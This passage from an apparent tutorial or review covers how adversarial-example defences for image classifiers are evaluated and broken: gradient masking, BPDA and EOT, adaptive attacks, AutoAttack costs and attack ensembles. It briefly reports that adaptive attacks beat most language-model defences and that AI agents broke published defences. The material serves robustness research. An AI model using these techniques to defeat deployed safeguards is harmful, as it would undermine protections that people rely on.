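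4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues expected two benefits. First, the recorded probabilities carry more information than a plain label (a badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1"), which should reduce overfitting to the training images. Second, a high temperature shrinks the gradient of the probabilities for the same logits, and they expected the weights to preserve this lower sensitivity after step 4.

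They tested the defence on 100 images per dataset, aiming at each of the nine wrong classes. The attack changed a few pixel values by a large amount and gave up after 112 values. These are its success rates, in percent:

| Temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| 5 | 24.67 | 67 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 points. Papernot and colleagues also reported that the average share of pixel values an attacker had to change on MNIST rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. But the attack could change at most 112 of the 784 values, or 14.29%, so the second figure probably reflects little more than that limit.

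### Why the earlier attacks failed

To assign a probability near 1 at temperature 100, the network needs logits about 100 times larger than usual. This explains the rise in total logit size from 5.8 to 482 that Carlini and Wagner measured. Step 4 then removes the division by 100 but keeps the large logits, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient of the probabilities to zero.

Papernot and colleagues had seen the tiny gradients and took them as evidence that the defence worked. At temperature 100, the average gradient entry was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Their software used 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about $10^{-38}$, so this measurement is weak evidence about the distance to the decision boundary.

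The attack in the original test and the older L-BFGS attack both failed because they used the gradient of the probabilities. A version of the pixel-changing attack that uses logits also failed, because it treats changes in all logits as equally important. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15, the attack rejects the change, although the least likely class has no chance of being predicted. Larger logits make such mistakes more common. Dividing the logits by $T$ restores the gradient for the single-step fast gradient sign attack, but that attack still failed, and this remained unexplained.

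The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a difference of logits, whose gradient doesn't vanish. It succeeded on every image, and the table gives its mean l2 distances.

| Target class | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "has added almost no value". That fits MNIST, where perturbations grew by 12% to 25%, better than CIFAR-10, where they roughly doubled. Still, the 0.36 measured on the distilled CIFAR-10 network is small compared with the means of 0.69 and 0.89 that Rony and colleagues measured with the same attack on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

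The temperature experiment is stronger evidence against the defence. On MNIST networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100, the pixel-changing attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as in the original paper. But the mean distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature made the pixel-changing attack fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further from the original images.

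Carlini and Wagner then broke the defence a second time without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary MNIST network with a high confidence parameter $\kappa$, which produces strongly misclassified images, and tested whether those images also fooled other networks. Nearly all of them transferred to a second ordinary network at $\kappa = 20$, but $\kappa = 40$ was needed for 100% to transfer to a distilled network. They advise anyone who proposes a defence to run a strong attack on it directly and to show that such high-confidence examples don't transfer to it.

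### Gradient masking

A strong standard attack can fail in the same way as weaker ones. The Carlini–Wagner attack broke only 2.6% of images on the CROWN-IBP network, while ALMA broke all of them. A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes this unavoidable, and describe three causes.

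The first is a step with no useful derivative. A defence called thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues run the forward pass through the real encoding and use the derivative of a similar smooth function in the backward pass. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. For defences that clean up the image before classifying it, the smooth function can be the identity, because the cleaned image is close to the original.

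Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% at an l∞ radius of 0.031, which BPDA reduced to 30%. In the same study, adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. This is probably because the network was trained on adversarial examples from an attack that the encoding had weakened.

Randomness is the second cause. One defence randomly switches off neurons, which makes the gradient different every time. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step and reduced accuracy to 0% at the same radius. Averaging over the defence's random choices is known as expectation over transformation (EOT). With ten gradients per step, a 100-step attack takes 2,000 passes instead of 200.

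The third cause is a long chain of computation, through which gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit. PixelDefend rebuilds the image with a generative model before classifying it, and its developers thought this process too difficult to differentiate through. An attack using an approximate backward pass reduced its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. For l2 they still used the Carlini–Wagner attack, but with better gradients.

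Ordinary adversarial training can also mask gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews the literature, describes a study that found masking in TRADES at certain batch sizes, learning rates and settings of its main parameter. Masking may also explain why bisection with Auto-PGD returned perturbations more than twice as long as ALMA's on the MNIST network trained with TRADES.

### Checks that expose a failing attack

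Several of the signs of masking are results that would be impossible if the attack were working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five of them, and Carlini and colleagues turn these and others into a longer checklist. The main checks are:

| Check | Result if the attack works |
|---|---|
| Remove the limit on perturbation length | Every image is eventually misclassified |
| Increase the radius | The success rate rises and never falls |
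| Compare many steps with a single step | Many steps do better |
| Double the number of steps | The success rate barely changes |
| Plot the attack's loss for one image | The loss improves at most steps |
| Try an attack without gradients, or examples transferred from a similar network | Both do worse than the gradient attack |
| Try 100,000 or more random perturbations | They find nothing that the gradient attack missed |
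| Fix a randomised defence's random choices | The attack succeeds |

The first check works because a long enough perturbation can turn any image into plain grey, which the classifier labels the same way whatever the original image was. On CIFAR-10, an l2 length of 27.7 is always enough. Carlini and colleagues give a tighter limit for MNIST, where the median distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is below 9. If an attack's median perturbation is longer than that, the attack has failed.

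*Keep It Real* (2025) tested compression as a defence by attacking classifiers that compress and decompress each image before classifying it. Its results illustrate the comparison with gradient-free attacks. The figures are robust accuracies in percent.

| Compression | Attack without the defence's gradients | Attack through its true gradients | Attack through a neural network that approximates it |
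|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 48.76 | 78.84 | 0.98 |
| JPEG | 60.76 | 5.19 | 0.24 |

Against Hyperprior, a learned compression method, the attack with less information did 30 points better, a clear sign of gradient masking. JPEG passes this check, but attacks using approximated gradients were stronger against it too.

Doubling the number of attack steps is the easiest check to misread. *MemLoss* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 52.10% with both 500 and 1,000 steps, and takes this as a sign that the defence doesn't obfuscate gradients. The matching results suggest that the attack has converged, but an attack that follows a zero gradient would also give the same result at both step counts. The Carlini–Wagner attack on CROWN-IBP would have passed this check, since ten times as many iterations hardly changed its success rate. Removing the limit on the perturbation's length reveals the problem,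 because 97% of images survived an attack without one.

Combining several checks gives better evidence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) varied the number of attack steps from 1 to 200 and the l∞ radius from 2/255 to 64/255. Accuracy fell as each increased, and the gradient-free Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks in AutoAttack. However, Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every item on their list of checks.

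### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works, and is limited only by the defence's own claim, such as its radius. Adaptation is needed because a standard attack has been shown to work only on earlier networks, and the new defence may differ from them in a way that makes the attack fail. This is the problem with the first column of the opening table.

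By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an attack of this kind, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they examined. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only known techniques, mostly gradient descent with a better loss.

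The choice of loss matters because even a perfect optimiser fails if the highest loss doesn't correspond to a wrong label. Some recent defences exploit this by adding dummy classes to the network and mapping any attacked image that lands in one back to its true label. An attack that only lowers the true class's score can then push images into a dummy class without causing an error, though the standard loss would be a reasonable choice on an ordinary network. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) presents an attack built for these defences.

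Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Results from AI agents have since begun to weaken that conclusion. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of attacks on published defences, the best combination of agents broke 87% of exercise-style defences and 37% of real ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 alone broke 13% of the real defences, and Opus 4 alone broke 30%. Newer models would probably break more.

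AutoAttack remains the usual first test, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites it together with the 2019 checklist. It is weaker against defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of these defences. It instead runs PGD for 200 steps with 20 averaged gradients per step, at radii that include an l2 radius of 1. This takes about 8,000 passes per image, each through both the cleaning model and the classifier.

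Other fields have repeated the mistake of testing defences with fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the language-model defences it tested, although the papers that proposed them had reported success rates near zero. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found the same problem in defences against the reconstruction of training data.

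### The whole curve or one radius

A minimum-norm attack has two advantages as a baseline. It has no limit on perturbation length, so any failure counts against the attack, and the first check is therefore built in. It also gives the whole robustness curve, so the result doesn't depend on which radius the evaluator chose. Cinà and colleagues point out that an attack can do well at one radius and poorly at another.

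Testing at a single radius can misrepresent the effect of defensive distillation on CIFAR-10. The mean adversarial distance is 0.17 for the undefended network and 0.36 for the distilled one. At radius 0.5, both networks would probably have near-zero accuracy, which would hide the doubling, while a test at 0.25 might make the defence look impressive. The curve of accuracy against radius shows a real but small gain.

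The radius also matters when comparing training methods. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares two fast forms of adversarial training, R-FGSM and N-FGSM, under AutoAttack. At an l∞ radius of 8/255, R-FGSM reaches 43.17% accuracy and N-FGSM reaches 44.43%. At 12/255, the figures are 0.00% and 30.32%. The networks were probably trained separately for each radius, so these results don't show how one network's accuracy changes with the radius. Still, a comparison at only the smaller radius would have missed the collapse of R-FGSM at the larger one.

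Testing at one radius is enough when a defence is claimed to work only up to that radius. If the claim is robustness to l2 perturbations up to 1.5, an adversarial example at 1.6 doesn't refute it, so an evaluator can use every pass to attack at 1.5. A minimum-norm attack is still worth running, since it sometimes finds adversarial examples within that radius for more images than a fixed-radius attack does.

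Fixed-radius attacks suit randomised defences better than minimum-norm attacks do. DDN and FMN save the closest image that the network mislabels at any step. If a randomised network mislabels an image 1% of the time, a 1,000-step run will almost certainly save a false success. Even a genuine minimum-norm example sits so close to the boundary that the next random draw may restore the correct label. A fixed-radius attack can keep going after its first success and use the whole radius to make the error more reliable. With either kind of attack, the evaluator should classify the final image again with fresh randomness. Athalye and colleagues also tried a strict version of this test, counting an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

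## Combining several attacks under one budget

Evaluators can't tell in advance which attack will fail on a new defence, so they run several on each image and keep the smallest successful perturbation. At a fixed radius, an image counts as broken if at least one attack breaks it. The combined result can't be worse than the best single attack's, because the norm of any successful perturbation is an upper bound on the minimum. But every attack adds passes through the model, so the evaluator has to decide how to divide the budget among them.

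### Why several attacks beat the best one

Croce and Hein give two reasons to combine attacks of different kinds. First, different attacks can break different images. If two attacks each break five images out of ten and four of those images are the same, together they break six. Second, an attack can fail almost completely on a network where a different one works well. Their tests show both effects. The figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

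| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Fast Adaptive Boundary, targeted | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative training loss, l∞ | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all, l∞ | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, l∞ | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Trained against l2 attacks, l2 | 74.70 | 72.91 | 73.18 | 83.10 | 72.91 |

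On the first network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone gave a robust accuracy of 89%, when the true figure was 0%. On the third, two attacks did about equally well on their own, but combining them lowered robust accuracy by over two percentage points more than either did alone, because each broke some images that the other did not.

On the last network, the combination was no better than targeted Auto-PGD alone. The same was true of all six l2 networks that Croce and Hein tested. For an ordinary network trained against l2 attacks, the main reason to run the other attacks is to guard against cases where targeted Auto-PGD fails.

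### AutoAttack's worst case

The four attacks in the table make up AutoAttack. Croce and Hein fixed all the attacks' settings so that users have nothing to tune, and these settings determine the worst-case number of passes. The three gradient attacks use 100 iterations per run. Auto-PGD takes two passes per iteration. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack takes three, plus three forward passes for its final line search. Square Attack uses only forward passes.

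| Part | Runs | Passes per run | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary, targeted | 9 | 303 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | | | 9,727 |

The parts run in this order, and each one attacks only the images that the earlier parts failed to break. An image that breaks in the first run therefore takes about 200 passes, and one that never breaks takes all 9,727. If $\rho$ is the robust accuracy at the end, and few images break after the first run, the average per image is roughly

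$$\text{passes} \approx 200 + 9{,}527\,\rho$$

Scionis and colleagues measured AutoAttack's passes on 30 defended models, which they label C1 to C20 for CIFAR-10 and I1 to I10 for ImageNet. The estimate comes close to their l2 measurements:

| Model | Trained against | Robust accuracy | Estimated passes | Measured passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C14 | l∞ attacks | 0.0% | 200 | 195 |
| C16 | l0 attacks | 7.4% | 905 | 903 |
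| I3 | l∞ attacks | 20.3% | 2,134 | 2,204 |
| C8 | l1 attacks | 62.2% | 6,126 | 6,116 |
| C11 | l2 attacks | 77.1% | 7,545 | 7,566 |

AutoAttack thus takes almost 40 times as many passes on the most robust model as on the one with no robustness, and nearly all of them are on images that it doesn't break.

### Cutting AutoAttack short

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes in *Less Is More?*. On one CIFAR-10 network under l2, AutoAttack had used a total of 199 passes per image after its first part, 1,709 after the second, 3,969 after the third and 8,112 after the fourth. The share of misclassified images was 16.1% after the first part and 17.2% after each of the others. The last two parts therefore took 79% of the passes and caused no further misclassifications, and they caused none on the other two l2 networks either.

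Square Attack raised the success rate on the k-winners-take-all network under l∞ from 75.6% to 86.5%. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD parts on standard robust models and the full set when there is reason to suspect gradient masking. But one of the main signs of masking is that Square Attack breaks images the gradient attacks missed, so running it on a small sample of the surviving images would be a sensible compromise.

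Researchers already take such shortcuts. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and tests only a quarter of the CIFAR images. Its reported accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. Accuracy measured on a random quarter of 10,000 images also has a sampling error of nearly one point, which matters when defences differ by less than that.

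Another way to save passes is to start with a faster attack. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023), which introduced SuperDeepFool, runs ten iterations of that attack before AutoAttack's four parts and reports that the combined set is up to twice as fast. The speed-up grows with the radius, as expected, because a fast first attack saves passes only on images that break, and more images break at a larger radius. By the estimate above, it could halve the total only if about 2% of the images or fewer survived.

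### RobustBench

Much of AutoAttack's influence comes from RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, at a fixed radius. On CIFAR-10, this radius is 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l∞.

The benchmark excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that solve an optimisation problem for every prediction, because standard attacks can't test them reliably. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The k-winners-take-all network prompted this rule. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced it to 7.40%.

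A separate column on the leaderboard gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved against each model, and it affects the order at the top. MeanSparse has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than the leading model's 73.71%, but it ranks second because a version of Auto-PGD that approximates part of the backward pass lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

### Ten radii instead of one

The number of passes AutoAttack takes also depends on the radius. At a small radius most images survive, so the run takes many passes. For each model's curve, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at the usual test radius and at nine others taken from percentiles of the distances their own attacks found.

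If the nine percentiles were evenly spaced from 10% to 90%, half of the images would survive on average, and the nine runs would take about 44,700 passes per image ($9 \times 200 + 4.5 \times 9{,}527$). Adding the usual radius brings the total to about 47,000 for I3 and 52,000 for C11.

Starting from the smallest radius and skipping images already broken would save only about 900 of these passes, because the unbroken images take up nearly all of them. Bisecting over the ten radii separately for each image would need only three or four radii per image and would cut the total to roughly a third. That would still be about 16,000 passes per image for I3 and 17,000 for C11, compared with 4,000 to 12,000 for the minimum-norm ensembles described next.

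### Choosing attacks by gain per pass

Scionis and colleagues start from a pool of minimum-norm attacks. The l2 pool contains DDN, FMN, ALMA, the two primal-dual attacks (PDGD and PDPGD) and the minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD with two different losses. Every attack also has nine targeted runs, and all except DDN and ALMA have five random restarts. Each of the 95 runs has 500 steps, or 1,000 passes, so running the whole pool would take 95,000 passes per image.

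They did this once for each model, saving the best distance after every ten passes. With these records, they could work out the result of any combination without attacking the models again. They then built the ensembles as follows:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. Consider every way to add a run or lengthen one, up to 1,000 passes per run in steps of 100.
3. For each, compute how much it would raise the optimality score, averaged over the models, and divide by the passes it adds.
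4. Make the change with the largest gain per pass.
5. Repeat until the passes run out or nothing raises the score.

A restart can be added only if the attack's ordinary run is in the ensemble, and a run targeting a less likely class can't be longer than one targeting a more likely class.

The invented example below has two attacks, A and B, and allows runs of only 200 or 1,000 passes.

| Ensemble so far | Option | Passes added | New score | Gain per 100 passes |
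|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, 200 passes | 200 | 80 | 40.0 |
| Nothing | A, 1,000 passes | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5 |
| Nothing | B, 200 passes | 200 | 70 | 35.0 |
| A (200) | Lengthen A to 1,000 | 800 | 95 | 1.9 |
| A (200) | Add B, 200 passes | 200 | 88 | 4.0 |
| A (200), B (200) | Lengthen A to 1,000 | 800 | 96 | 1.0 |
| A (200), B (200) | Lengthen B to 1,000 | 800 | 92 | 0.5 |

The rule picks a short run of A, then a short run of B, and then lengthens the run of A. It would never pick a third attack that scored 79 on its own but found the same perturbations as A, because that attack would add nothing.

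Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, had used a similar rule at a single radius, choosing the attack that broke the most additional images per iteration. They proved that the resulting ensemble breaks at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) times as many images as the best possible ensemble with the same number of iterations. The proof relies on diminishing returns. An attack adds only the images that the ensemble hasn't already broken, so it can't add more to a large ensemble than to a smaller one contained in it.

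Distances have the same property, since a new run shortens an image's best distance by less if that distance is already short. But the guarantee doesn't automatically apply here because restarts and targets are restricted, and Scionis and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic.

The saved records may also understate how well short runs can do. A 400-pass allocation seems to mean the first 400 passes of a 1,000-pass run, since a user can later resume the same run with more passes. For attacks with a fixed step-size schedule, a run planned for 400 passes might find shorter perturbations, but the user couldn't extend it in the same way.

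### The l2 ensembles

The table shows how many passes the rule gave to each attack with a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 per image.

| Attack | Runs | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | Ordinary | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | Targeted | – | – | 2,000 |
| PDGD | Ordinary | 400 | 500 | 1,000 |
| PDGD | Restarts | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| PDGD | Targeted | – | 2,200 | 2,500 |
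| Minimum-norm Auto-PGD, DLR | Ordinary | 400 | 700 | 700 |
| Minimum-norm Auto-PGD, DLR | Restarts | 700 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Minimum-norm Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Ordinary | 500 | 600 | 600 |
| Minimum-norm Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Restarts | – | 300 | 300 |
| Minimum-norm Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Targeted | – | – | 200 |

DDN and FMN are absent from all three, although DDN ranked first in AttackBench. ALMA, which did badly on some networks in that benchmark, gets a full run at every budget. An attack that fails on some models wastes only its own passes in an ensemble, so one that succeeds where the others fail can be more useful than a reliable attack that duplicates them.

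### Results on 13 new models

Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 of the 30 models and tested them on the other 13, with 1,000 images per model. The average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the choice of attacks carries over to similar new models.

With 4,000 passes, the l2 ensemble's optimality score was at least as high as AutoAttack's on 12 of the 13 models. On the other, C16, AutoAttack scored 99.99% and the ensemble 99.86%. The average score over all 13 models was 97.1% for AutoAttack, 98.8% for the ensemble with 4,000 passes and 99.6% for the ensemble with 12,000.

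These scores favour the ensembles in two ways. They measure how close an attack comes to the best result in a pool that supplied all of the ensembles' attacks but doesn't include AutoAttack. Joining AutoAttack's ten points with straight lines also overestimates robust accuracy wherever the true curve bends upwards, as it usually does near its end. Part of the gap may therefore come from the scoring.

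Robust accuracy at the usual radius avoids both problems, and by this measure the l2 ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models, at every budget. With 12,000 passes, they reduced robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. The largest gains came on ImageNet. On I3, at radius 3.0, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images unbroken, while the ensembles left 16.8%, 15.7% and 15.5% with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes, respectively.

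AutoAttack averaged only 2,204 passes per image on I3 because most images broke early. It spent about 9,700 passes on each image it failed to break, and the smallest ensemble broke at least 35 of those images with fewer passes, 4,000 each. One possible reason is that every gradient run in AutoAttack stops after 100 iterations, while ALMA gets 500.

The gains depend on the kind of model. None of the 13 was trained specifically against l2 attacks, and 12 were trained against l∞ attacks. The four models with l2 training were all in the group used to choose the ensembles, so they should have favoured the ensembles if anything. Yet AutoAttack was just as strong on them:

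| Model | AutoAttack | AutoAttack's passes | Ensemble, 4,000 passes | Ensemble, 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 73.4% | 7,217 | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| C5 | 70.3% | 6,918 | 70.5% | 70.4% |
| C11 | 77.1% | 7,566 | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| C13 | 73.3% | 7,205 | 73.3% | 73.3% |

For these models, the smallest ensemble computes the whole curve with little more than half of AutoAttack's passes, but it does not improve on AutoAttack at radius 0.5. Someone who needs only that radius could run just the two Auto-PGD parts of AutoAttack, which take at most 2,000 passes per image and would probably give nearly the same result.

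### Where AutoAttack stays ahead

The advantage is smaller under other norms. The table gives the number of models, out of 13, on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Score, 4,000 passes | Score, 12,000 passes | Robust accuracy, 4,000 passes | Robust accuracy, 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| l2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| l∞ | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

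Under l∞, AutoAttack's robust accuracy was 0.2 points lower on average, even when the ensemble had 12,000 passes. The largest gap was on I6, where AutoAttack reached 32.2% with 3,244 passes and the largest ensemble reached 33.1%. Scionis and colleagues point out that their rule optimises the whole curve, which puts the ensembles at a disadvantage at any single radius. Most of the differences are one to three images out of 1,000.

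AutoAttack also has the advantage on models that mask their gradients. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it can't faithfully test such defences, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. They could add attacks like Square Attack, but they would have to count passes differently because these attacks use no backward passes.

Another limit is the computation needed to build the ensembles. For l2 alone, 95,000 passes per image on 1,000 images and 17 models come to about 1.6 billion passes. Users of the finished ensembles don't have to repeat this work, and someone who adds a new attack needs to run only that attack. But a new attack can also change the best known distances, which changes every score.

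### Rankings that change with the radius

When Scionis and colleagues varied the radius, the AutoAttack rankings changed on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Under l∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

The defence score ranks defences without requiring a choice of radius. It is the area under a model's curve divided by the area for an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the most robust real model for that image. The table compares this score with AutoAttack's results at the usual l2 radius of 0.5.

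| Model | Trained against | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Rank | Defence score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | l2 attacks | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| C19 | l∞ attacks | 71.1% | 4 | 59.5% | 8 |
| C4 | l∞ attacks | 70.9% | 5 | 58.3% | 9 |
| C8 | l1 attacks | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| C9 | l1, l2 and l∞ attacks | 58.9% | 16 | 60.4% | 7 |

C19 beats C9 by 12 points at radius 0.5, but their curves cross at a larger radius, and C9 is slightly ahead when the whole curve is counted. C8 rises from 14th place at radius 0.5 to third over the whole curve, so its accuracy must fall much more slowly beyond 0.5 than that of the l∞-trained models that rank above it there.

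The defence score still involves a choice about radius, because it gives equal weight to every radius up to the largest distance found for any image on any model. A long tail of images that are hard to break can therefore raise a model's score even if its accuracy is mediocre at the radii that matter in practice. Scionis and colleagues advise looking at the curve itself when the choice between two defences depends on a particular range of radii.

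Ranking models takes fewer passes than measuring distances precisely. In six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm, the order of the models was the same with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes. An evaluator can therefore reject a weak defence early. Under l∞, the curve for C9 after 4,000 passes already lay entirely below the curve for C6 after 12,000. More passes could only lower C9's curve further, so an evaluator could skip the remaining 8,000. If the new model's curve lies above or close to the old one's, the evaluator has to continue, because the remaining passes might still reverse the order.
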